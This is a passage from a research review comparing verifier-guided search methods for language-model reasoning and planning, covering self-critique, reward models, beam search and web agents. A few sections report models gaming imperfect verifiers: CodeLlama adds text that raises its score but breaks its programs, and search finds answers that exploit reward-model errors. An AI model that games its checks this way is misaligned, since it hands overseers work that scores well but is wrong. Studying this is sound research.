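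When CodeLlama-13B judged its own programs on arithmetic problems, iterative correction got 10.2% right, compared with 39.4% for a single answer. The model tended to copy a program and add explanations in English instead of fixing it. These additions raised the verifier's score because they shared words with the problem, but they stopped the program from running. In the database tests, the correction loop sometimes found a correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher. With the best verifier, this happened in 15 of the 37 Spider questions that re-ranking answered correctly and iterative correction did not.

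Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods. On Bird, with CodeLlama-13B as the verifier, it averaged 296 seconds per question, while re-ranking averaged 17. Re-ranking could have sampled many more than five programs in the time tree search took, so tree search had an advantage in the comparison.

The 90% threshold is specific to this generator, five samples and a tree search that completes every branch. Even with a perfect verifier, tree search had a statistically significant advantage over re-ranking only on Spider. The simulated errors were also independent of one another, whereas a real verifier tends to repeat its mistake on similar programs. GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct program in 93.8% of pairs on the arithmetic task, which is above the threshold, but Chen and colleagues did not test it in a full search because of the cost.

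### Ranking positions and accepting answers

GPT-4's judgements helped Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24, but in the critique loop they led to slightly fewer correct answers than a single attempt. Tree of Thoughts used them mainly to rank unfinished positions, while the critique loop used them to decide when to stop and which answer to return. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) calls this final check the "goal test" and notes that a language model's goal test can be inconsistent when it depends on a quality score.

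Ranking candidates can tolerate more verifier errors than returning the first approved one. Suppose there are 15 candidates, only one of them good, and a verifier approves good candidates 79% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, roughly GPT-4's measured rates for complete expressions. A program that keeps five candidates, taking approved ones first and filling any remaining places at random, keeps the good one about 84% of the time. A program that checks candidates in random order and stops at the first approved one returns the good one only 41% of the time. A bad candidate among the five mostly adds computation, since the program can still drop it at the next level, whereas returning a bad answer ends the search.

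This tolerance depends on keeping alternatives. Tree of Thoughts did much worse when it kept one position per level instead of five. Chen and colleagues' tree search followed the highest-scoring partial program and needed a very accurate verifier.

Other differences also favoured Tree of Thoughts. Its scoring prompt let GPT-4 try calculations, much like the written checks that raised the critique loop's result from 3% to 32%. Its program also split each game into single equations, which are easier to write than a complete solution.

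Stechly and colleagues estimated that one Tree of Thoughts search cost as much as 150 sampled reasoning chains. To compare the two approaches at equal cost, they gave GPT-4 up to 150 direct attempts per game with a sound verifier. It solved 70% of games, close to the 74% for tree search. This suggests that many attempts and an arithmetic checker could replace nearly all of the tree search. However, Yao and colleagues had found a correct solution among 100 direct answers in only 33% of games. The two groups probably used different versions of GPT-4 or different settings, and tree search might also have done better under Stechly and colleagues' conditions. Running both methods on the same version would settle the question.

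### Kambhampati's position

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and a co-author of both self-critique studies, argues that language models supply ideas and that something outside them must ensure that the results are correct. In Kambhampati (2024), *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he separates knowing about a domain, such as what actions exist and what they usually achieve, from assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. He thinks language models are good at the first and that many claims about planning mistake it for the second. For example, a wedding plan can look complete because nobody checks whether its steps can be carried out in order.

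In his group's early tests, GPT-4 solved about 30% of Blocksworld problems. His main evidence is that its performance collapsed when they disguised the names of actions and objects. Standard planning programs had no trouble with the change because they use only the rules. The collapse is good evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar words, but weaker evidence that it did no planning at all, since misleading names could also make it harder to carry out a sound method.

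Kambhampati also warns about people who keep prompting a model until it gets the answer right. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people watching. A person who already knows the answer and decides whether to ask again is acting as the verifier. He therefore asks who certifies the final answer and whether the extra prompts add knowledge about the problem.

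His group's alternative is LLM-Modulo. The language model proposes a plan, a set of external critics checks it, and the system sends their objections back to the model until all the critics accept. The model can also help in other ways, such as drafting a description of the domain for people to correct. In the strict version, each requirement has at least one sound critic, so the system never returns a plan that breaks the rules it was given. For real tasks without such critics, Stechly and colleagues suggest combining critics that each check one aspect of a plan, though the guarantee then depends on how reliable those critics are.

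This proposal faces two practical objections. A sound critic requires a precise description of the task, which most everyday planning tasks lack. Where such a description exists, an ordinary planning program can often use it to find the plan without a language model. LLM-Modulo is therefore most useful where people can write a checker but have no good planner.

### Having the model write the search program

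Another approach still relies on a program for correctness but does not have the language model propose every step. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, had language models write two pieces of code for each kind of problem. The successor function lists every position that one legal move can reach, and the goal test checks whether a position is a solution. For the Game of 24, the successor function would take the remaining numbers and return every result of combining two of them. An ordinary search program then uses this code on every problem in the collection. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes the search as breadth-first, which means it examines all positions one move away, then all those two moves away, and so on.

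Katz and colleagues tested four search problems from earlier work on language models and solved every instance with a few calls to the model. They report that the methods they compared against needed hundreds of thousands of calls across the same instances and were much less accurate. If the code is correct, the search is sound and complete.

At first, a person had to work with the model to correct the code. *Automating Thought of Search* (2024) replaced that person with unit tests, small programs that check the code on known cases and return the errors to the model. This version also reached 100% accuracy in all the domains tested. A person still had to write the domain-specific tests, so the system continued to rely on human knowledge.

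These results support Kambhampati's view that language models are useful sources of knowledge. But the method works only on problems whose legal moves a program can list, and breadth-first search becomes impractical when the number of positions grows quickly.

### Newer models checking their own plans

The strongest reply to the self-critique studies is *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), by Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They used a similar loop with models from October 2024. Their critique prompt usually included a formal definition of the domain. They instructed the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check whether they held and write out the resulting state. In some versions, the model judged each plan five times and the program took a majority vote.

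The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Pro after up to ten rounds of criticism. The last column comes from the same loop with a sound plan checker.

| Task | First plan | Self-critique | Self-critique with voting | Sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | – | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
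| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | – | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder problems | 18.9% | 32.8% | – | 38.8% |

On the smaller Blocksworld problems, self-critique with voting achieved 95% of the improvement available from a sound checker, compared with about a third for GPT-4 in the earlier studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld, so the method needs a fairly capable model.

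Bohnet and colleagues also tested the critique prompt with parts removed, using 1,000 Blocksworld problems with up to seven blocks. The full prompt without worked examples raised success from about 56% for the first plan to 79.5%. Removing the domain definition lowered success to 74.4%, and also removing the numbered checking procedure lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt no longer told the model to verify each action, success fell to 57.5%, barely better than the first plan. The model could check plans reliably, but mostly when people had written down how to do it. This fits the definition of latent capability, with the checking procedure as part of the scaffold.

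The best results, 85.5% and 89.3%, used a critique prompt with eight worked examples whose verdicts the researchers had confirmed with a plan checker, so they had some outside help. The examples probably mattered little, because the version without them did equally well on the larger Blocksworld problems. A more important gap is that the study did not compare self-critique with a vote among an equal number of independent plans. However, the sound-checker column shows that the generator could produce many of the missing plans within the loop, and that Gemini's judgement was usually good enough to select them.

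This is strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot usefully verify their own plans. Self-critique is still not sound, however. False acceptances remained the most common error, and self-critique trailed a sound checker by 13 percentage points on the larger Blocksworld problems. These planning problems also state their rules explicitly, so the model can check a plan against a list. The results may not carry over to tasks where the model has to decide what counts as a mistake.

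*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained for reasoning check their plans without such prompts. It used three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that larger model's output), with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models attempted 500 problems in five planning domains. Whenever a model wrote a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", a monitoring program copied the model's state, prompted the copy to write down the plan so far and sent that plan to a sound checker. The original model continued without seeing any of this.

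When the plan so far contained an illegal action, the models changed it by the next check only 32% to 37% of the time. They left legal plans intact, or extended them, more than 91% of the time. They sometimes abandoned plans that were already complete and correct. In Miconic, a domain about moving passengers by lift, the largest model failed on 32 of 100 problems, and in 27 of those it had written a valid plan earlier in its reasoning.

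The measurements are somewhat noisy, because the copied model's summary of the plan agreed with human readings in only 87.5% of 128 cases. Models that had not revised an illegal plan by the next check also often corrected it several checks later. Even so, the results indicate that these models were slow to detect their own errors and did not reliably identify a finished solution.

Xu and colleagues then let the checker intervene, using two versions to separate the benefit of stopping the model from the benefit of giving it feedback. The simpler version stopped the model as soon as it had written a valid plan. The full version also reported illegal actions and prompted the model to try a new approach if the same error kept recurring.

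| Method | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Stop at the first valid plan | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% |
| Stop, report errors and ask for a new approach | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Up to three complete attempts, with error reports after each | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Both kinds of intervention | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

For the 14-billion-parameter model, saving valid plans added about 5 percentage points, and the error reports and new approaches added another 18. For the largest model, each added about 5. The smallest model gained little from any of them, because it rarely produced a valid plan and often couldn't use the error reports. A sound verifier was most valuable for a generator that was often close to a correct plan.

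A standard planning program, Fast Downward, solved all 500 problems, so anyone who already had the formal description that the checker used did not need the language model in these domains. Xu and colleagues also ran tests in VirtualHome, a simulated household for which they had a checker but no ready-made planner. There, the full version raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20% to 59% and the largest model's from 34% to 52%, while generating roughly three times as many tokens.

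The models that Xu and colleagues tested are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and those in the DeepMind study date from 2024, so neither study shows how reliably today's strongest models check their own plans. The DeepMind results do show that GPT-4's failures are not a permanent limit, and both studies found that a sound checker usually still improved results.

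## Benchmark comparisons using learned verifiers

Most mathematics written in ordinary language has no sound checker, so search systems for it rely on trained reward models. These models make mistakes, and the benchmark studies mostly test whether searching step by step still beats sampling whole answers and picking one.

### From ranking answers to scoring steps

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an influential early verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which also introduced the GSM8K benchmark. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final number, and trained the verifier on those marks. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and they used the top-ranked one as the answer. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model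 that wrote one answer per problem, a gain they compared to making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy peaked at about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because larger samples contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels of individual solution steps. Choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the kind of label may not explain the whole difference. Both models ranked only finished solutions, so the results don't show that step scores can guide a search.

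### What each kind of label measures

Human labels record whether a step is valid. In PRM800K, published by Lightman and colleagues, annotators stopped at the first mistake, so the data contain little about the steps after it. Labels made by completing a partial solution many times instead estimate the generator's chance of success from that point.

A step's validity doesn't always match its chance of leading to a solution. For example, the Game of 24 opening 4 + 9 = 13 is valid arithmetic but can't lead to a solution. An error that the generator usually notices and corrects is invalid but hardly lowers the chance of success. A sound but difficult approach can have a low success rate because the generator can't carry it out.

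The chance of success is more useful to a search, but labelling it this way with 16 completions per step takes up to 160 completions for a ten-step solution. An outcome value model instead uses the final result as the label for every step of a solution. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained such models on 50 sampled solutions per GSM8K problem and 100 per MATH problem. Suppose 100 solutions begin in much the same way and 30 of them end correctly. That beginning is then labelled 1 thirty times and 0 seventy times, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.3. The model therefore learns to estimate the chance of success without any extra completions, although each label is noisier.

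A verifier's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the solutions it was trained on. Snell and colleagues first trained a verifier on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, and used it with a PaLM 2 model. Even best-of-N easily found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They suspected that GPT-4's solutions were too different from PaLM 2's, so they trained a new verifier on completions from their PaLM 2 model. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) points out that training a verifier for every generator takes a lot of computation, and that when the verifier was trained on another model's solutions, the best search method depends on the verifier as well as on the problem.

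### Beam search, lookahead and best-of-N by difficulty

Snell and colleagues gave each method the same number of sampled answers, up to 256, on 500 MATH problems. Best-of-N and beam search both ended with a score-weighted vote, so the main difference between them was that beam search pruned answers before they were complete.

Beam search did significantly better than best-of-N with small compute budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worst at any given budget, because it uses much of its compute on trial continuations.

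These averages combine very different results on easy and hard problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently did better than best-of-N. In the hardest group, no method made much progress.

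Their explanation is that the verifier is mostly right about easy problems, so a stronger search mainly finds answers that exploit its remaining errors. Some of these answers ended in repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder problems the generator rarely produces a correct solution, so even imperfect guidance helps. Weighted voting probably also helps best-of-N on easy problems. Independent samples tend to agree on the correct answer, whereas the beams that survive a search often share an opening and any mistake in it.

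With only 16 samples, choosing the best method for each group nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-64. This is slightly weaker than the efficiency gain of more than fourfold claimed in the paper's summary. Sorting the problems by the verifier's average score worked about as well as sorting them by true success rates, so the method doesn't need the right answers. It does need an estimate of difficulty, and that estimate used 2,048 samples, 128 times the 16 counted in the comparison. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that they left these samples out. Each group also contained only 100 problems, half of which were used to choose the method for the other half.

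The basic pattern is now standard advice. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), recommends beam search for hard questions with few samples and best-of-N for simple tasks with many. For Monte Carlo tree search, it recommends a reward model that is at least 90% accurate, about the level at which tree search began to outperform the alternatives in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

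### One generator and one verifier on 23 test sets

The widest comparison is in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), which used 23 test sets ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems. It used two published models without further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier. The verifier is a process reward model that its developers had trained on GSM8K and MATH problems.

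| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 | 79.8% | 82 |
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search, four beams | 71.9% | 210 |
| One beam, best of six candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Majority vote of eight | 71.4% | 82 |
| One beam, adaptive number of candidates | 71.4% | 143 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

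No tree search beat best-of-8 on average, although beam search generated 2.6 times as much text and MCTS 11 times as much. The differences among these three methods were not statistically significant. The search with a single beam and six candidates per step used less compute than best-of-8 and was only about one percentage point less accurate.

Pass@8 and best-of-8 are computed from the same eight answers, so the gap between them measures the verifier's selection errors. On about 7% of problems, the generator wrote at least one correct answer but the verifier scored a wrong one higher. Better selection alone would solve these problems, without a better generator or sampling method. Majority voting, which uses no verifier, reached 71.4%, so the trained verifier gained only 1.3 of the 8.4 points available above the vote.

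Part of that gap comes from lucky guesses rather than verifier errors, though. About a third of it is on three multiple-choice test sets, AQuA, MMLU-STEM and a set from the Chinese university entrance exam. These guesses inflate pass@8, and a good process verifier should give a guess with faulty reasoning a low score.

The average for MCTS is also misleading. On MMLU-STEM it scored 31.7%, while the vote, beam search and best-of-8 all scored between 72% and 75%. A drop that large on one test set may well have a technical cause. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, which is still a gain of only 0.4 points for 11 times the text.

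MCTS looked better on the hardest problems. On 60 problems from two years of the AIME competition, it solved 15 and best-of-8 solved 9. Pass@8 was 13, so MCTS solved at least two problems that none of the eight samples solved. This fits Snell and colleagues' finding that search helps on difficult problems, but the counts are small, and sampling with as many tokens as MCTS used would also have found more solutions.

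### Why partial scores are weaker guides

Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between the verifier's scores and the correctness of the final answer. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on most kinds of problem outside GSM8K and MATH, the datasets the verifier was trained on.

They take the decline as evidence that the verifier misjudges early steps, but some of it would occur even with a perfect verifier. Suppose half of the continuations of a partial solution succeed. The correct score for that partial solution is 0.5 however a particular continuation turns out, so the score can't separate the successes from the failures. Early scores must correlate less with the final result because less of the result is settled at that point. The measurements don't show how much of the decline comes from verifier error, but a tree search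 has to act on the early scores either way.

A better test of the scores is to rely on them more heavily and see what happens. If they ranked partial answers correctly, the best method would be to find the highest-scoring next step and take it. Cinquin and colleagues designed an adaptive search for this purpose. It keeps sampling candidates for the next step as long as the expected improvement exceeds a fixed cost:

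$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0, f-m)\right] > c$$

Here $m$ is the best score so far, $f$ is the unknown score of the next candidate and $c$ is the penalty for drawing it. If the best score is 0.8 and the next is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, the expected improvement is 0.05, so the program samples again only if $c$ is below 0.05. This method was significantly less accurate than best-of-8. Taking the best of 20 candidates per step instead of 6 didn't help. MCTS ranked highest among the tree searches when they were compared set by set. This version of MCTS scored only completed solutions.

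Greedy best-first search scored 46.0% mostly because it reached a complete answer in only 53% of cases, while the other methods nearly always finished. A version that favoured deeper positions finished 57% of the time and scored 48.1%.

### An early lead that disappears

Yu and colleagues studied the effect of widening a search. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators, but first trained each on the benchmark's training problems, so neither model was strictly frozen. A search with $b$ beams sampled $8b$ candidates per step and kept $b$. The researchers compared the coverage (pass@k) of the $b$ finished solutions with that of $b$ independent samples.

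With one finished solution on GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead of independent sampling. By the time each method had 16 solutions, search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, independent sampling caught up with search guided by an outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The table shows the percentage-point difference in coverage between search and independent sampling for DeepSeekMath on the MATH benchmark. The unfamiliar problems come from a difficulty level that Yu and colleagues left out of the training data.

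| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
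| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, search lost most on the harder and unfamiliar problems. Yu and colleagues traced where failed searches guided by the outcome value model went wrong. In 77% to 89% of them, the program at some step had one or more partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer, and it dropped them all. The researchers identified these by completing each candidate 4 or 16 times, so a few may have counted as promising only because of a lucky completion.

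This result is compatible with Snell and colleagues' finding that beam search helped most on fairly hard problems, because the two studies used different measures. Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the one answer the system returned, while Yu and colleagues measured coverage, meaning whether any finished answer was correct. Thirty-two beams that descend from a few openings explore a narrower range of solutions than 32 independent attempts, even if their average quality is higher. Coverage is the right measure when a sound checker will examine all the answers afterwards, as with formal proofs. For a system that must return one answer without such a checker, losing 20 points of coverage may matter much less than losing 20 points of accuracy.

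The comparison is also uneven because search generated about eight times as much text as independent sampling for the same number of finished solutions. This makes its losses at 32 solutions more striking and its lead at one solution less impressive, since search had eight candidates at each step and the baseline had one.

One remedy was to choose the surviving candidates at random, with higher scores making survival more likely. This raised the chance of keeping at least one promising beginning by between 2 and 12 percentage points. It worked even when a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. A nearly random choice of 8 candidates from 64 was therefore more likely to keep a promising beginning than the verifier's top 8. The scores may still have been useful, because a random selection is more varied and variety improves results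 on this measure. But the result suggests that a wide search should not keep only the highest-scoring candidates.

Yu and colleagues did not try larger verifiers or more training data. They think missing labels in the public data they used may have weakened their process reward model, which generally did worse than the outcome value model.

### The verifiers of 2026

If the verifier is the main weakness, better training should help tree search more than best-of-N. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, provide some evidence that it does. Their verifier, RSP, combines human step labels with cheaper outcome labels and allows for solutions that recover from an error. For each step $t$, it estimates the probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks valid reasoning and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs invalid reasoning. The probability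 that the reasoning is valid after the step is then

$$p_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,p_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(1-p_{t-1})$$

Suppose the reasoning so far is probably wrong, with $p_{t-1} = 0.2$, and the next step looks like a correction, with $\alpha_t = 0.05$ and $\beta_t = 0.8$. The probability that the reasoning is correct then rises to 0.83. Because each value depends on the one before, a label on the final result also provides a training signal for the earlier steps.

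The following results are for MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues used. The generator was a frozen Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 65.8% of the problems when it generated one answer per problem. The best-of-N figures are averages over five sample sizes from 8 to 128, with a mean of about 50. The beam search kept 4 beams and considered 48 candidates per step, so the two methods generated roughly similar amounts of text.

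| Verifier | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Outcome labels only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Both kinds of label, steps scored separately | 78.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 79.9% | 75.8% |
| RSP | 78.3% | 79.8% |

The choice of verifier changed the best-of-N result by at most 4 points and the beam search result by 18. With a verifier trained only on human step labels, beam search did worse than a single answer, although the same verifier improved best-of-N by 10 points. This is consistent with validity labels being a poor guide to which partial solution to continue. This verifier also had much less training data, which may explain part of the difference.

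Among the verifiers in the table, beam search beat best-of-N only with RSP, by 1.5 points, or about eight problems. Best-of-N with the Qwen verifier scored practically the same as beam search with RSP. With a much improved verifier, tree search thus performed about as well as simple sampling on this benchmark, which is a better result than in the earlier studies but not a clear win.

Gan and colleagues credit the improvement to linking successive steps. In a control experiment, they kept the formula but stopped the outcome labels from training the earlier steps, and beam search accuracy fell by 6.7 points. In the trained model, however, the link is usually weak. Raising $p_{t-1}$ from 0 to 1 would typically raise $p_t$ by only about 0.09. The formula may therefore matter more for spreading the training signal than for describing how errors persist.

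*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) tries to make better use of existing verifiers by accounting for the uncertainty of their scores. It reports consistently higher accuracy than best-of-N and beam search on MATH-500, using frozen Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters and budgets of 4 to 256 candidate paths. This result is more favourable to tree search and fits the view that many of the failures come from trusting noisy scores too much. However, the methods may use different numbers of tokens even when they have the same path budget.

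### Small models that match larger ones

The most attractive claim for verifier-guided search is that it lets a small model do the work of a large one. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, give an example with two models from the same family:

| Benchmark | 3B model | 3B model, beam search with 8 beams | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
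| GSM8K | 88.9% | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| MATH-500 | 60.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 19.5% | 30.4% | 32.7% |

The search closed about 80% of the gap on the two harder benchmarks, but without a majority-vote or best-of-8 baseline, we can't tell how much of this required tree search. The system also contains a second model, the verifier. In their timing tests, Jeong and colleagues used a verifier with 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the generator, and its developers had trained it specifically on mathematics.

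A model's arithmetic per token is approximately proportional to its number of parameters, so the two systems can be roughly compared by counting one unit per billion parameters. If the accuracy test used the same verifier, eight beams require 8 × 3 units for generation and 8 × 7 for verification, a total of 80 for each token of solution length. The 32-billion-parameter model writing one answer requires 32. The small system would need less memory but about 2.5 times as much arithmetic, most of it in the verifier. Verification takes a smaller share of the time than of the arithmetic, because the verifier can read all the tokens of a step at once, while the generator has to write them one after another.

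Snell and colleagues made a more careful comparison that includes the cost of training the generator. They estimate training compute as 6 operations per parameter per training token, and running compute as 2 per parameter per generated token. Making a model $M$ times larger multiplies both. Someone who keeps the small model can spend the difference on extra samples, and so can afford to generate $k$ times as much text, where

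$$k = M + 3(M-1)\,\frac{\text{training tokens}}{\text{tokens generated by one-answer use}}$$

The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters. If answering each problem once would generate 0.16 times as many tokens over the model's lifetime as training used, the small model can generate about 258 answers per problem with the same total compute. At a ratio of 0.79 it can generate 63, and at a ratio of 22 only 16, because heavier use spreads the compute used to train the large model over more answers.

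With these budgets, search with the small model usually won on easy and medium problems under light use, while the larger model usually won on hard problems or under heavy use. The comparison still favours the small model, because the larger model wrote only one answer per problem, with no voting, and the formula doesn't count the verifier or the measurement of difficulty.

### What the comparisons hold equal

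None of these studies fully equalises cost, and they depart from it in different directions.

| Study | What the methods share | Text generated by tree search | Cost of running the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Number of sampled answers | About the same as best-of-N | Not in the budget |
| Cinquin and colleagues | No common budget | 0.7 to 11 times best-of-8 | Not in the token counts |
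| Yu and colleagues | Number of finished solutions | About 8 times independent sampling | Not counted |
| Gan and colleagues | No common budget | Similar at 48 candidates per step | Not counted |
| Jeong and colleagues | Benchmarks only | Several times one answer | Measured only in the timing tests |

None of the five comparisons counts the compute used to train the verifier. That compute matters little if one verifier serves millions of problems, but it can make up most of the total if every new generator or subject needs its own. Leaving out training can also hide the source of a gain. RSP has only 4 billion parameters, but the suppliers of its outcome labels had filtered them with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, so some of the larger model's knowledge probably reached the small verifier through the data.

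Token counts leave out waiting time as well. In beam search, every candidate must finish its step and receive a score before the program can choose which ones to continue, so short candidates wait for long ones. Jeong and colleagues found that this waiting took a median of 20% to 55% of the total running time, with larger shares on harder problems. Letting candidates continue before their scores arrive reduces the wait but produces text that the program later discards. With more than eight requests running at once, this extra work made the method slower than ordinary beam search. Jeong and colleagues recovered much of the loss by dropping unpromising candidates early, sharing computation between candidates with identical beginnings, and scoring candidates in larger batches. Best-of-N avoids the problem because its answers don't wait for one another and the verifier reads each one only once.

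## Search guided by environments, game rules and program tests

A learned verifier can only estimate whether a step will work. In some tasks, a program can try the step, by clicking a link or running code, and record the result. The result may contain facts the generator never learned, so the system can solve problems that the generator could not solve from its own knowledge.

### Web agents

A web agent is a language model connected to a browser. A program shows the model the current page, the model chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and the program carries it out.

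Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted Monte Carlo tree search to such agents. Their system, LATS, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without training either. RAP had its model predict the result of each action, but LATS carries out the action and reads the real result. From each position the model usually proposes five actions. It scores each new position after seeing what the action did, and the program combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action:

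$$V(s) = \lambda\,\mathrm{LM}(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s)$$

Here LM is the model's score, SC is the measure of agreement, and λ was 0.5 or 0.8 depending on the task. When a run fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the program adds the note to later prompts.

The table shows results with GPT-3.5. Each HotpotQA question requires at least two Wikipedia passages to answer. WebShop is a simulated online shop. Its score is the average percentage of the requested features that the purchased product has, and an attempt succeeds if the product has all of them. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting without search, and Reflexion retries after writing notes on its failures.

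| Method | HotpotQA, correct | WebShop, score | WebShop, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one run | 32% | 53.8 | 28% |
| ReAct, best of 50 or 30 runs | 38% | 59.1 | 32% |
| Reflexion | 51% | 64.2 | 35% |
| LATS | 63% | 75.9 | 38% |

On HotpotQA, the environment reported to the agent whether each answer was correct. The 63% therefore measures how often LATS found an answer that the environment confirmed, which is easier than answering unaided. But more attempts alone don't explain the gain, since 250 ReAct runs reached only 42%. Without the model's own scores for unfinished runs, LATS got 37% right, even though the environment still reported whether each final answer was correct. Removing the notes lowered the result by only 5 points.

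The WebShop evidence is weaker. LATS's 6-point lead in success rate over repeated ReAct runs amounts to three of 50 tasks. LATS also had a higher average score than a model that other researchers had fine-tuned for web navigation, but that model bought a fully matching product more often, in 45% of tasks.

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested best-first search on working copies of real websites, also without training any weights. At each page, the program samples 20 replies from the agent and tries the five most common actions. GPT-4o then scores the run so far from screenshots, giving 1 if it has succeeded, 0.5 if it is on the way to success and 0 if it has failed. The program averages 20 of these scores. After at most 20 pages, it goes to the highest-scoring page it has found and continues from there.

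Search raised the GPT-4o agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, many of which involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. Without search, the agent reached only 19.8% on VisualWebArena when given 30 actions instead of 5. Search helped an agent using Llama 3 70B even more on that benchmark, raising its success rate from 7.6% to 16.7%. But GPT-4o still provided the scores that guided the search, so part of this gain reflects a stronger model's judgement rather than ability Llama already had.

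Koh and colleagues varied the scorer on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, keeping GPT-4o as the agent:

| Scorer | Success |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one verdict | 28.5% |
| LLaVA 34B, average of 20 verdicts | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 verdicts | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 verdicts | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

Averaging 20 verdicts added 8.5 points over using a single verdict, a larger gain than switching from LLaVA to GPT-4o produced. GPT-4o's averaged verdicts produced about two thirds of the gain from a perfect success check. Even with that check, the agent failed more than half of the tasks, partly because it could take only five actions and some tasks need ten or more.

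The advantage of tree search over repeated complete attempts is less clear. When the agent made several full attempts and GPT-4o picked the best, success levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Tree search with a budget of five pages used about as much computation as five attempts and reached 32%, a difference of about four tasks. Reaching 37% took a budget of 20 pages, although the levelling-off suggests that more complete attempts would not have closed that gap.

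### Actions that cannot be undone

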